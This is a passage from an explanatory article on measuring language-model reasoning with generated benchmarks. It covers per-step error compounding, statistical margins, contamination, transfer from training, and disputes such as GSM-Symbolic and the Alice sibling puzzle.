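
A model that is right 99% of the time on each step fails almost every 500-step item, even though no step is harder than any other. Its accuracy on whole items halves with every 69 steps at 99% per step and every 693 steps at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets it handle items about ten times as long. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, one of the puzzles in the River Crossing dispute, takes 1,023 moves. A model that is right on 99.9% of moves would finish it 36% of the time.

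Malek and colleagues give this as one reason for the falling curves in their tasks, which they describe as growing more tedious without becoming more difficult. A curve that drops to zero may therefore reflect a constant rate of small slips or an ability that gives out at some depth. These checks help to tell them apart:

| Check | Small constant slips | A missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the rate per step, `accuracy^(1/k)`, at each depth | It stays about the same | It drops beyond some depth |
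| Give the model single steps, with the correct state before each | It is nearly always right | It often fails on one kind of step |
| Find the first wrong step in each solution | The errors spread along the solution | They gather at one kind of step |
| Run the same item several times | The errors vary, and a majority vote helps | The same error returns |

A score of 90% on ten-step problems implies about 99% accuracy per step. At that rate, the model should score about 81% on 20-step problems. If it scores 20% instead, its accuracy per step has fallen to about 92%, so a constant error rate doesn't explain the drop. Pan and Williams recorded the correct value of every intermediate step and found that models which could solve the bare calculations often went wrong at the first hidden step of the story. Accumulated errors would not produce that pattern, because no earlier step could have introduced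 an error.

The formula can also test other explanations. For a hidden event at depth ten, the model has to write the state before and after each event, about 20 states, while a question about stated events needs only 11. At 98% accuracy per state, the model would get 67% of the hidden-event questions right and 80% of the stated-event questions. The extra writing could explain a gap of 13 points, far less than the 56-point gap between GPT-5.4's two scores.

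Real steps are rarely independent, and an error in one step does not always change the final answer. In Pan and Williams's example `[MAX 3 7 [MIN 1 9 5] 2]`, the inner minimum is 1 and the answer is 7, but a model that took the minimum to be 5 would still answer 7. In a story about who owns a chess piece, a mistake about an earlier owner does not affect the answer if the last event is a sale that names the new owner. Models may also notice and correct their own errors. In all these cases, accuracy is higher than the formula predicts.

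Differences between items also change the shape of the curve. Imagine that a model gets every step right on half of the items but only 90% of steps right on the other half, perhaps because they use a confusing template. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, which would give 8% accuracy at 50 steps if it applied to every item. Actual accuracy would be about 50%, because the model would still solve all of the easy half and almost none of the other half. A curve that falls steeply and then levels off often means that two kinds of item are mixed together, although guessing on a multiple-choice test can also make the curve level off.

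In long stories, however, the rate per step can fall because the model has to find each fact among more text. The scores can then look as if the model is unable to reason beyond a certain depth. Padding short chains to the same length, as in the example with the invented scores, would reveal the effect of the extra text.

### How precise a score is

A score from a limited number of items also contains chance. For an accuracy `a` measured on `n` independent items, the usual 95% margin is:

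`margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)`

Each cell in the depth and complexity grid has 80 items, so a score of 50% has a margin of about 11 points in either direction and is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 39% to 61%. The difference between two such cells has a margin of about 15 points. Even if true accuracy were the same in all 60 cells, about three would have scores outside their margins by chance, so a steady decline across a row of the heat map is much stronger evidence than a single dark square. Over all 4,800 stories, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points. The gap between stated and hidden events is therefore real, but the overall scores of GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 are within 0.6 points of each other, which is too close to rank them.

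Reducing the margin of error to 5 points takes about 385 items, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 1,070. A generator can easily produce that many, so the cost of running the models is usually what limits the number of items.

The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If a model answers 20 out of 20 items correctly, it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Pan and Williams use, avoids this:

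`(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`, with `z = 1.96`

The 95% confidence interval for a score of 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. Malek and colleagues used 20 problems per setting, so a model with a perfect score in their results could still fail one in ten problems of the same kind.

Both formulas assume independent items, and items from one generator often are not. Each story in the grid can supply up to six questions about stated events, on the owner, the possessor and the condition of an object, at the end and at an earlier point. If a model loses track of the object early on, it may get all six wrong. The 480 possible questions in a cell then contain less information than 480 questions from separate stories. With `m` questions per story, the effective number is roughly:

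`n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)`

Here `ρ` measures how similar the results are within a story, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. At `ρ = 0.5`, the 480 questions give about as much information as 137 independent ones, and the margin of error at 50% accuracy is 8.4 points instead of 4.5.

Templates create larger groups of related items. If 10,000 items use 20 templates equally and a model misreads one template, 500 items go wrong together. The margin for 10,000 independent items, about one point, is correct for new items from the same 20 templates but doesn't cover a different set of 20. To estimate how much the score would vary with different templates, a builder can repeatedly redraw whole templates at random, with all their items, and see how much the score moves. With very few templates this estimate is unreliable, and the only remedy is to write more of them. When stories have several questions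 each, the builder can redraw whole stories in the same way.

Comparisons between models are more precise when every model gets the same items. Suppose one model answers 48 of 80 items correctly and another answers 38, a difference of 12.5 points. If they got separate sets of items, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If they got the same items, and 14 were solved only by the better model and 4 only by the other, the margin would be about 10 points. It is smaller because items that both models solve or both fail no longer add noise.

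None of these margins covers variation from outside the test, such as differences between training runs. The grid paper trained each of its own models only once, and it warns against relying on gaps of a few points to rank models.

### One success or every success

Most benchmarks report single-try accuracy, the chance that one attempt is right. Some report instead how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, while people who depend on a model may care more about whether every attempt does. If a model has the same chance `p` on every item, and its attempts are independent, these are:

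`at least one of k attempts right = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ`

`all k attempts right = pᵏ`

The model with 61% accuracy at 50 steps would solve 98% of items at least once in four tries, but only 13% on all four. Readers of a high score should check which measure it reports.

Models with the same single-try accuracy can score differently when each item is run several times. A model that always fails the same 3% of items scores 97% however often the test is repeated. A model that fails at random on 3% of attempts gets all four of four tries right on only 89% of items. Faulty gold answers make a model fail the same items every time, so repeated runs are a useful way to find items to audit.

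*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, measured this kind of reliability on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. People wrote the questions, so it is not a generated benchmark. It has 544 prompts in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries and succeeded at least once in every family. When success had to hold across repeated runs and variants, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

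These figures don't estimate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, which favours questions that cause occasional slips. Visual perception also accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and those errors can't arise in a generated story without pictures. The method applies to generated benchmarks better than the figures do. A generator can produce the variants with almost no extra work by keeping the hidden world and changing the names, the order of unrelated facts or the template. The builder can then report how many worlds a model handles correctly in every version and on every run.

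### Where models stand

In 2025, the best reasoning models could still fail generated tasks whose only difficulty was their length. OpenAI's o1 counted words almost perfectly in the settings shown above, but its accuracy fell below 40% when it had to count three or more different words in paragraphs of at least 2,000 words. Malek and colleagues found similar declines when models evaluated logical formulas, solved arithmetic stories and planned trips between cities. The models they tested are now several generations old.

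A more recent measure is Ai2's *StateBench* (2026), a benchmark that the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, announced in November. It tests whether a model can keep track of things that change over a long text, such as the values of variables in a program or the people who hold an object in a story. Its sequences have up to 64,000 changes. The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), distinguishes four levels of difficulty according to the form of each change. Suppose `a` starts at 8 and `b` at 11, and `a` is about to take the value of `b`:

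| Level | The change as written | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | `a` is 8, its starting value again | Find any statement about `a` |
| By value | `a` becomes 11 | Find the latest statement about `a` |
| By self-reference | `a` increases by 3 | Add up the increases since the last fixed value |
| By reference | `a` takes the current value of `b` | Follow both variables through every exchange |

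The generator writes a sequence at the hardest level, then rewrites its changes to produce versions for the other three levels. All four versions have the same variables and the same number of changes in the same places, so differences in score between levels cannot come from the number of variables or changes. Many earlier depth tests lacked this control.

The paper tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and asked them to write out the final values. All four did well on the two easier levels, which require finding the latest value in a long text. On the two harder levels, which require keeping track of a value as it changes through the text, they fell to chance level once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

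Wording also affects the scores. Each sequence comes in six forms, including program code, spreadsheet instructions and people moving between rooms. The open models in the study, which included two 7-billion-parameter models from Ai2's Olmo 3 family, did much better when the changes appeared as "magic numbers" scattered through an essay than as spreadsheet instructions. Some small models were near-perfect on the easiest level in one of these two forms and near chance in the other. The paper's main results for the open models use each model's best form, so they overstate how well a model does with an arbitrary one. Even so, all of these models performed at chance on the hardest level at every length.

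It is harder to tell whether the leading models lack an ability or accumulate slips. The levels have equal numbers of changes, but the paper found that in a typical item, an altered value could affect the final result at 8% of steps on the two easier levels and about 75% on the two harder ones. With changes by value, only the latest statement about each variable matters, and there are at most 16 main variables. An early slip is more serious with changes by reference because it can carry through to the final result.

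The longest items use about 15 tokens per change, so 10,000 tokens hold roughly 650 changes and 64,000 tokens roughly 4,200. If three quarters of the changes matter and a model handles each of those correctly 99.9% of the time, the formula for slips gives an accuracy of about 61% at the shorter length and 4% at the longer. One slip in a thousand would therefore be enough to produce a collapse in the same range as the one in the paper.

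The researchers also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on StateBench itself, and these give better evidence of a real limit. On the hardest level, they did not fully learn even the training lengths of 8 to 256 changes. Recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one word to the next, learned those lengths perfectly but also failed on much longer sequences. The paper's theory also suggests a limit, but it covers only a single pass through the network, and a model that writes out intermediate values makes many passes. A direct test of the leading models would be to ask for all the values after every 100 changes and then restart from the correct ones. If accuracy stayed high on every stretch, slips would explain the collapse.

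## What a score shows about reasoning elsewhere

Even a very precise score measures performance only on the kind of item that one generator produces, but readers usually want to know something broader. If a model can follow a chess piece through ten sales and loans, they may expect it to work out who owns a house from a folder of contracts. Only evidence from outside the benchmark can show whether that expectation is reasonable.

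### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. A high score on CLUTRR, for example, is good evidence that a model can combine family relations in short stories. It is weaker evidence that the model can combine other kinds of relation, and weaker still that it is good at reasoning in general.

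Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how benchmark builders handle this problem. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, which 29 experts then read. About 78% of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or reported uncertainty. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

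Several of the review's recommendations matter for generated tests. Builders should say which parts of an ability they leave out, and test side skills separately, such as following a strict answer format. They should also check the quality of all items, especially those made by a program, and sample from the whole range of relevant tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A generator has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. Ten thousand random items represent the generator's settings very well, but the builder chose those settings, and they may have little in common with the questions people ask about real families or contracts.

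A benchmark can be valid for one claim and not for another. The review's worked example is GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues consider generally valid as a test of how well models answer grade-school mathematics questions, but they are less satisfied with it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Contamination by the generator

Fresh items stop a model from recalling the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of other items from the same generator or a similar one. The model will then have practised the templates, the rules and the usual steps to an answer.

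In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) objects to benchmarks that generate new questions because models can learn the form and structure of questions as well as particular numbers. Fodor cites an estimate that familiarity with a type of task raised the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by about 20 percentage points. The rule-theory experiment with BERT, described earlier, gives more direct evidence. BERT did well on new items from the sampler that produced its training data, but much worse on items from another sampler that used the same logic.

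Practice can teach a real skill, as it does for people who solve many Sudoku puzzles. The difficulty is that a score on new Sudoku puzzles cannot show whether the practice helped with anything else. To find out, the builder has to keep more than the test items out of the training data:

| What is new in the test | Example | What a high score makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | Another family, with the same sentences and rules | The model recalled individual answers |
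| Templates | Facts in wordings that the training data never used | The model relied on familiar sentences |
| Rule set | A loan becomes a gift after two more events | The model applied a fixed procedure for the old rules |
| World type | Training on families, testing on directions | The skill works only for one subject |
| Generator | A program that another team wrote independently | The model learned one program's habits |

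REASONING CORE changes the rules from item to item in some of its tasks. Its planning generator creates new actions, along with their conditions and effects, whereas many planning tests use the same block-stacking puzzle every time. A model therefore can't succeed by learning one puzzle well. But the actions still share patterns because the same program generates them, so a test from an independent generator would still add information.

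Bean and colleagues recommend that builders hold back some items for later testing. For a generated benchmark, this offers little protection if the code is public, because anyone can produce millions of equivalent items for training. Keeping a whole rule set or generator private is more useful.

### Does practice on generated problems help elsewhere?

Sileo and colleagues tested this by continuing the training of SmolLM3-3B-Base, an open model with 3 billion parameters. One version trained on educational web pages and instruction data. In the others, problems from one of four generated collections made up 20% of the training text, and the number of training updates stayed the same. The fourth collection, Procedural Warmup, contains abstract tasks with symbols. These are average scores over five runs:

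| Added problems | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REASONING CORE | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| REASONING GYM | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 | 42.1 |

DROP, described earlier, tests reading with counting and arithmetic. LogiQA has logic questions and ARC-Challenge has science questions. MMLU covers many academic subjects, but this version leaves out mathematics, formal logic and computer science.

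The gain of 8.6 points on DROP is the best evidence here that practice on generated problems can help with text that people wrote. It is much larger than the variation between runs, which was only about one point. Learning to give short answers, which DROP rewards, may explain part of the gain. Short answers alone are probably not enough to raise the score, though, because Procedural Warmup also has them and lowered it.

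The gain of 1.7 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, is much less certain, since scores varied by about 1.1 points between runs. It is also evidence of transfer only to similar problems, because Sileo and colleagues used the set's language tasks during development and kept for the final test its algorithmic tasks, which are more like the generated problems. Even so, training on the other three collections of generated problems lowered this score. A collection can also help with one kind of reasoning test and hurt another. Training on REASONING GYM raised the DROP score by six points and lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by three.

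The comparison probably favours REASONING CORE, because its builders designed its answers for this kind of training but used the other collections with their original prompts. The defects they found in REASONING GYM and SynLogic may also have lowered those collections' results. The largest models trained had about 3 billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently.

Sileo and colleagues trained a smaller model on one REASONING GYM task at a time and measured its progress on other tasks. Tasks that the model hardly learned generally helped little, but tasks it mastered helped no more than the others. Tasks it had only partly learned helped most. They suggest that mastering a task with a narrow range of answers may teach little that is useful elsewhere. A near-perfect score after training is therefore poor evidence that a model has gained a general skill.

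Learning the correct procedure did not guarantee transfer either. Sileo and colleagues wrote training text that spelled out every step of standard algorithms for parsing sentences and finding paths through networks. Models trained on this text did worse on other tasks than models trained on the answers alone.

All these results concern what training on generated problems does to a model. They do not show that an existing model that outscores another on a generated test will also do better elsewhere. Showing that requires comparing how different tests rank the same models.

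### Do different tests rank models alike?

Two tests should rank models in a similar order if they measure the same ability, and less similarly if they measure different ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked both expectations with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks with problems in their scores and compared the rankings on the rest, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

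Desai and colleagues found that models' scores on different reasoning benchmarks correlated with one another, but about as strongly with their scores on knowledge benchmarks. When they predicted which individual questions each model would answer correctly, assuming a single ability for both kinds of benchmark worked almost as well as assuming a separate ability for each. A model's position on a reasoning benchmark may therefore mainly reflect how capable it is overall. They did not remove the effect of overall ability, so a smaller difference between reasoning and knowledge could still exist.

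The format of a test also affects how it ranks models. Across benchmarks of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. The effect was strongest for benchmarks in which a language model marks the answers. A builder validating a generated test should therefore also compare it with tests in other formats, since two tests may agree mainly because both use multiple-choice questions.

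The study offers a simple check for a single benchmark, where `|ρ|` is the size of the correlation, whatever its direction:

`difference = average |ρ| with tests of another ability − average |ρ| with tests of the named ability`

A positive result suggests that the benchmark's name misdescribes what it measures. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a difference of 0.15 in favour of reasoning when scored for accuracy. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at noticing that information is missing.

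The same check would work for a generated benchmark, and Desai and colleagues have published their models' results for others to use. If the rankings on a new test about families had an average correlation of 0.70 with reasoning tests and 0.72 with knowledge tests, the builder would have little reason to claim that the test measures reasoning in particular. But the study does not separate generated benchmarks from human-written ones, so it can't show how well a generated test predicts the ranking of models on everyday tasks.

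### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

In the best-known argument about what such scores mean, both sides used the same templates. As described at the start, *GSM-Symbolic* made 50 new versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems by changing names and numbers. These are the results for six of the 25 models:

| Model | Original problems | New versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | −7.9 |
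| Phi-3 Medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | −6.5 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | −6.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | −5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | +0.6 |

The paper states that all models got worse, but GPT-4o's score barely changed and Llama 3 8B's rose slightly. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Another variant, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered the score of Phi-3 Mini, a small model, by more than 65%.

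The researchers, most of them at Apple, defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, not copying steps from memory. They concluded that current models could not do this and instead imitated steps from their training data. They also suspected that some models had been trained on the original GSM8K problems.

#### Statistical objections

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) argued that much of the evidence was weaker than it looked. *GSM-Symbolic* had treated it as a warning sign that scores varied between the 50 sets of new versions. But a model that makes occasional slips will score differently on each set. If it gets each of `N` independent problems right with probability `p`, the standard deviation of the number of right answers is:

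`√(N × p × (1 − p))`

For Llama 3 8B, with `N` = 100 and `p` = 0.74, the formula gives a standard deviation of 4.4 points from chance alone, while the actual standard deviation was 2.9. For GPT-4o, the formula gives 2.2 points and the actual figure was 1.9. Both models' scores varied less than the formula predicts, probably because some templates are consistently easier than others.

The new versions can also be harder. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, and the answer is 14 bouncy balls. The template allows totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so it could never produce the original problem. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that Phi-3.5 Mini, if it always chose the correct operations, would get the arithmetic right 86.6% of the time with smaller, more natural numbers and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's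 total drop in accuracy of 5.9 points, although the estimate covers only one template.

Długosz and colleagues, whose retest was described at the start, found the same shift towards larger numbers across the whole set. When they allowed for it, four of their eight significant score changes were no longer significant. But a change that is not significant may still be real. With only 100 original problems, a score of 88% has a margin of error of about six points, so a moderate drop is hard to confirm.

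Their results also give the original claim some support. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral lost accuracy only when the prompt used the usual GSM8K worked examples, and large numbers explained little or none of the loss. For these two models, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from training.

#### The wording objection and newer models

Statistics cannot explain the much larger drops on GSM-NoOp, but the wording of the problems might. A reader told that five kiwis were small may wonder whether to count them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this objection in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with added clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, the models' scores fell by about as much as in the original study.

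OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and kept 117 of the 945 problems. In one clause it rejected, three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could easily change the answer. In one it kept, some of the boys were siblings of some of the girls. On those 117 problems, all three models scored within two points of their results without the added clause.

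GPT-4o is the most useful case because the original study also tested it, and its score fell there from 94.9% to 63.0%. Progress in AI cannot explain why the same model now did well, so the choice of clauses must matter a great deal. With 117 problems, a drop of a few points could go unnoticed, but not a drop of 30.

However, the filter may have removed difficult but fair problems along with the ambiguous ones, because a clause that is easy for GPT-5.5 to dismiss is probably easy for other language models too. When Opus 4.6 did the judging, it kept 36% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two models often disagreed. A better test would be to have people judge the clauses without seeing any model's answer. The kiwi problem would probably pass, since small kiwis are still kiwis and nothing in the story suggests that Oliver threw them away.

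If accuracy drops by more than chance would explain on new versions of the problems, and the new numbers are no harder, then the original score depended partly on something other than the solution steps. The drop doesn't show what that was, or that the model never reasons. High accuracy on the new versions is unlikely to come from memorised answers. But every version has the same solution steps, so high accuracy can't show that the model would find the steps for a new kind of problem.

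### Alice and her siblings

A puzzle about one family gives clearer evidence of failure. Alice has four brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models this question with four different pairs of small numbers. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters.

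GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. Each version had 60 trials, so chance could move its score by at most about 13 points in either direction. The numbers never exceeded seven, so arithmetic is unlikely to explain the difference.

The study also included control questions about the same family, such as how many brothers Alice's sister has and how many girls there are in total. The second question has the same answer as the original puzzle and requires the same addition. Models answered the control questions reliably, so they could read the story, add the numbers and recognise Alice as a girl. They failed when they had to work out the family relations from her brother's position. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better on average, but their scores also changed a lot when the numbers in the puzzle changed.

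These changes in score show that the models were not applying one reliable method to the puzzle, since such a method would work equally well for two sisters or five. They do not show how well the models would do on other family problems, or why particular numbers led to more errors.

High accuracy would be harder to interpret now, because a recent model may have been trained on many examples of the puzzle, even if none had the exact numbers used in a test. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on data from the puzzle, its accuracy rose from zero to a high level across the versions. REASONING GYM, which developers use for training, has a generator for the same kind of sibling question.

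Such a model could also have learned just to add one to the number of sisters. That rule gives the right answer for every pair of numbers in the original puzzle. A builder could expose the rule by replacing Alice with a boy. If Adam has four brothers and two sisters, each of his brothers also has two sisters, but a model that always adds one would answer three.

### When the model can write and run code

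Solving a generated problem takes two steps. The model has to translate the story into facts and operations, and then work out the result. If it can run code, a computer does the second step. For the zoo problem from earlier, a model could write:

`lions = 4; elephants = lions + 5; total = lions + elephants`

If a word problem asks for the total number of two kinds of animal, a model that answers with code still has to understand that the total includes both kinds, but it doesn't have to add them. The score then mainly measures how well the model translates the problem into a formal one. Długosz and colleagues saw part of this effect when they asked models to answer with a short Python function, which a computer then ran. Large numbers no longer had a significant effect on accuracy. The small model phi-2 also stopped doing worse on the new versions of the problems, which suggests that arithmetic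 had been its main difficulty.

Code matters even more for long chains of events. A program can follow a lamp through 1,000 moves without error, so mistakes no longer build up during the calculation, although mistakes in translating the story into events still can. If the story uses fixed templates, the model may need to read only a few examples to recognise the patterns and write a program that converts the whole story into events. The benchmark then tests whether the model can rebuild the generator's solver. Paraphrases by human writers make this approach much harder.

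Tools that do less than a full program can also change what a score means. Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026), in *GraphWalk*, asked models to find a way through ten small mazes. In one version, the prompt contained the whole maze. In the other, the models explored the maze with a tool that listed the open squares next to their position, and a second tool that checked their path:

| Model | Whole maze in the prompt | With tools |
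|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | Not tested |
| o4-mini | 100% | Not tested |

The tools recorded which squares the model had visited and gave each square's distance from the goal, but they did not search for a route. The models had less to remember and some guidance about where to go. GPT-4.1's rise from 10% to 100% therefore shows that it could make good local choices with this help, but it may have been as poor as before at planning a route unaided. The test also used only ten mazes, and a perfect score on ten is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

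A score with tools is often more useful, because many people use models that can run code. But it should not appear in the same ranking as scores without tools. A builder who reports both scores lets readers see whether a model has trouble understanding the problem or carrying out the steps.

### Which conclusions a score supports

The table assumes that the builder has already checked the gold answers and the scorer.

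| Conclusion | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The model can solve new items from this generator at about this rate | Supported | The items must be a random sample at the same settings, with the same prompt and tools |
| The model did not recall the answers | Supported under conditions | The builder generated the items after the model's training or kept them private |
| The model followed the intended reasoning | Supported under conditions | Known shortcuts score much lower, and the written steps are valid |
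| The skill extends to other rules or subjects | Supported under conditions | The model also does well on rule sets, world types or generators absent from its training |
| One model is better than another at this task | Supported under conditions | Both had the same items and tools, and the gap exceeds the margin of error |
| Training on this generator improves other abilities | Supported under conditions | Someone has measured the improvement on those abilities, in a similar model |
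| A drop on changed items shows that the model relied on what changed | Supported under conditions | The drop is larger than chance, and the new items are clear and no harder |
| A drop on changed items shows that the model cannot reason | Unsupported | Arithmetic, wording or one weak skill can cause the same drop |
| The model with the higher score is better at reasoning in general | Unsupported | One generator covers a narrow range of tasks, and rankings on reasoning and knowledge tests are hard to separate |
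| A high score with code shows that the model can follow long chains unaided | Unsupported | The computer carried out the chain |
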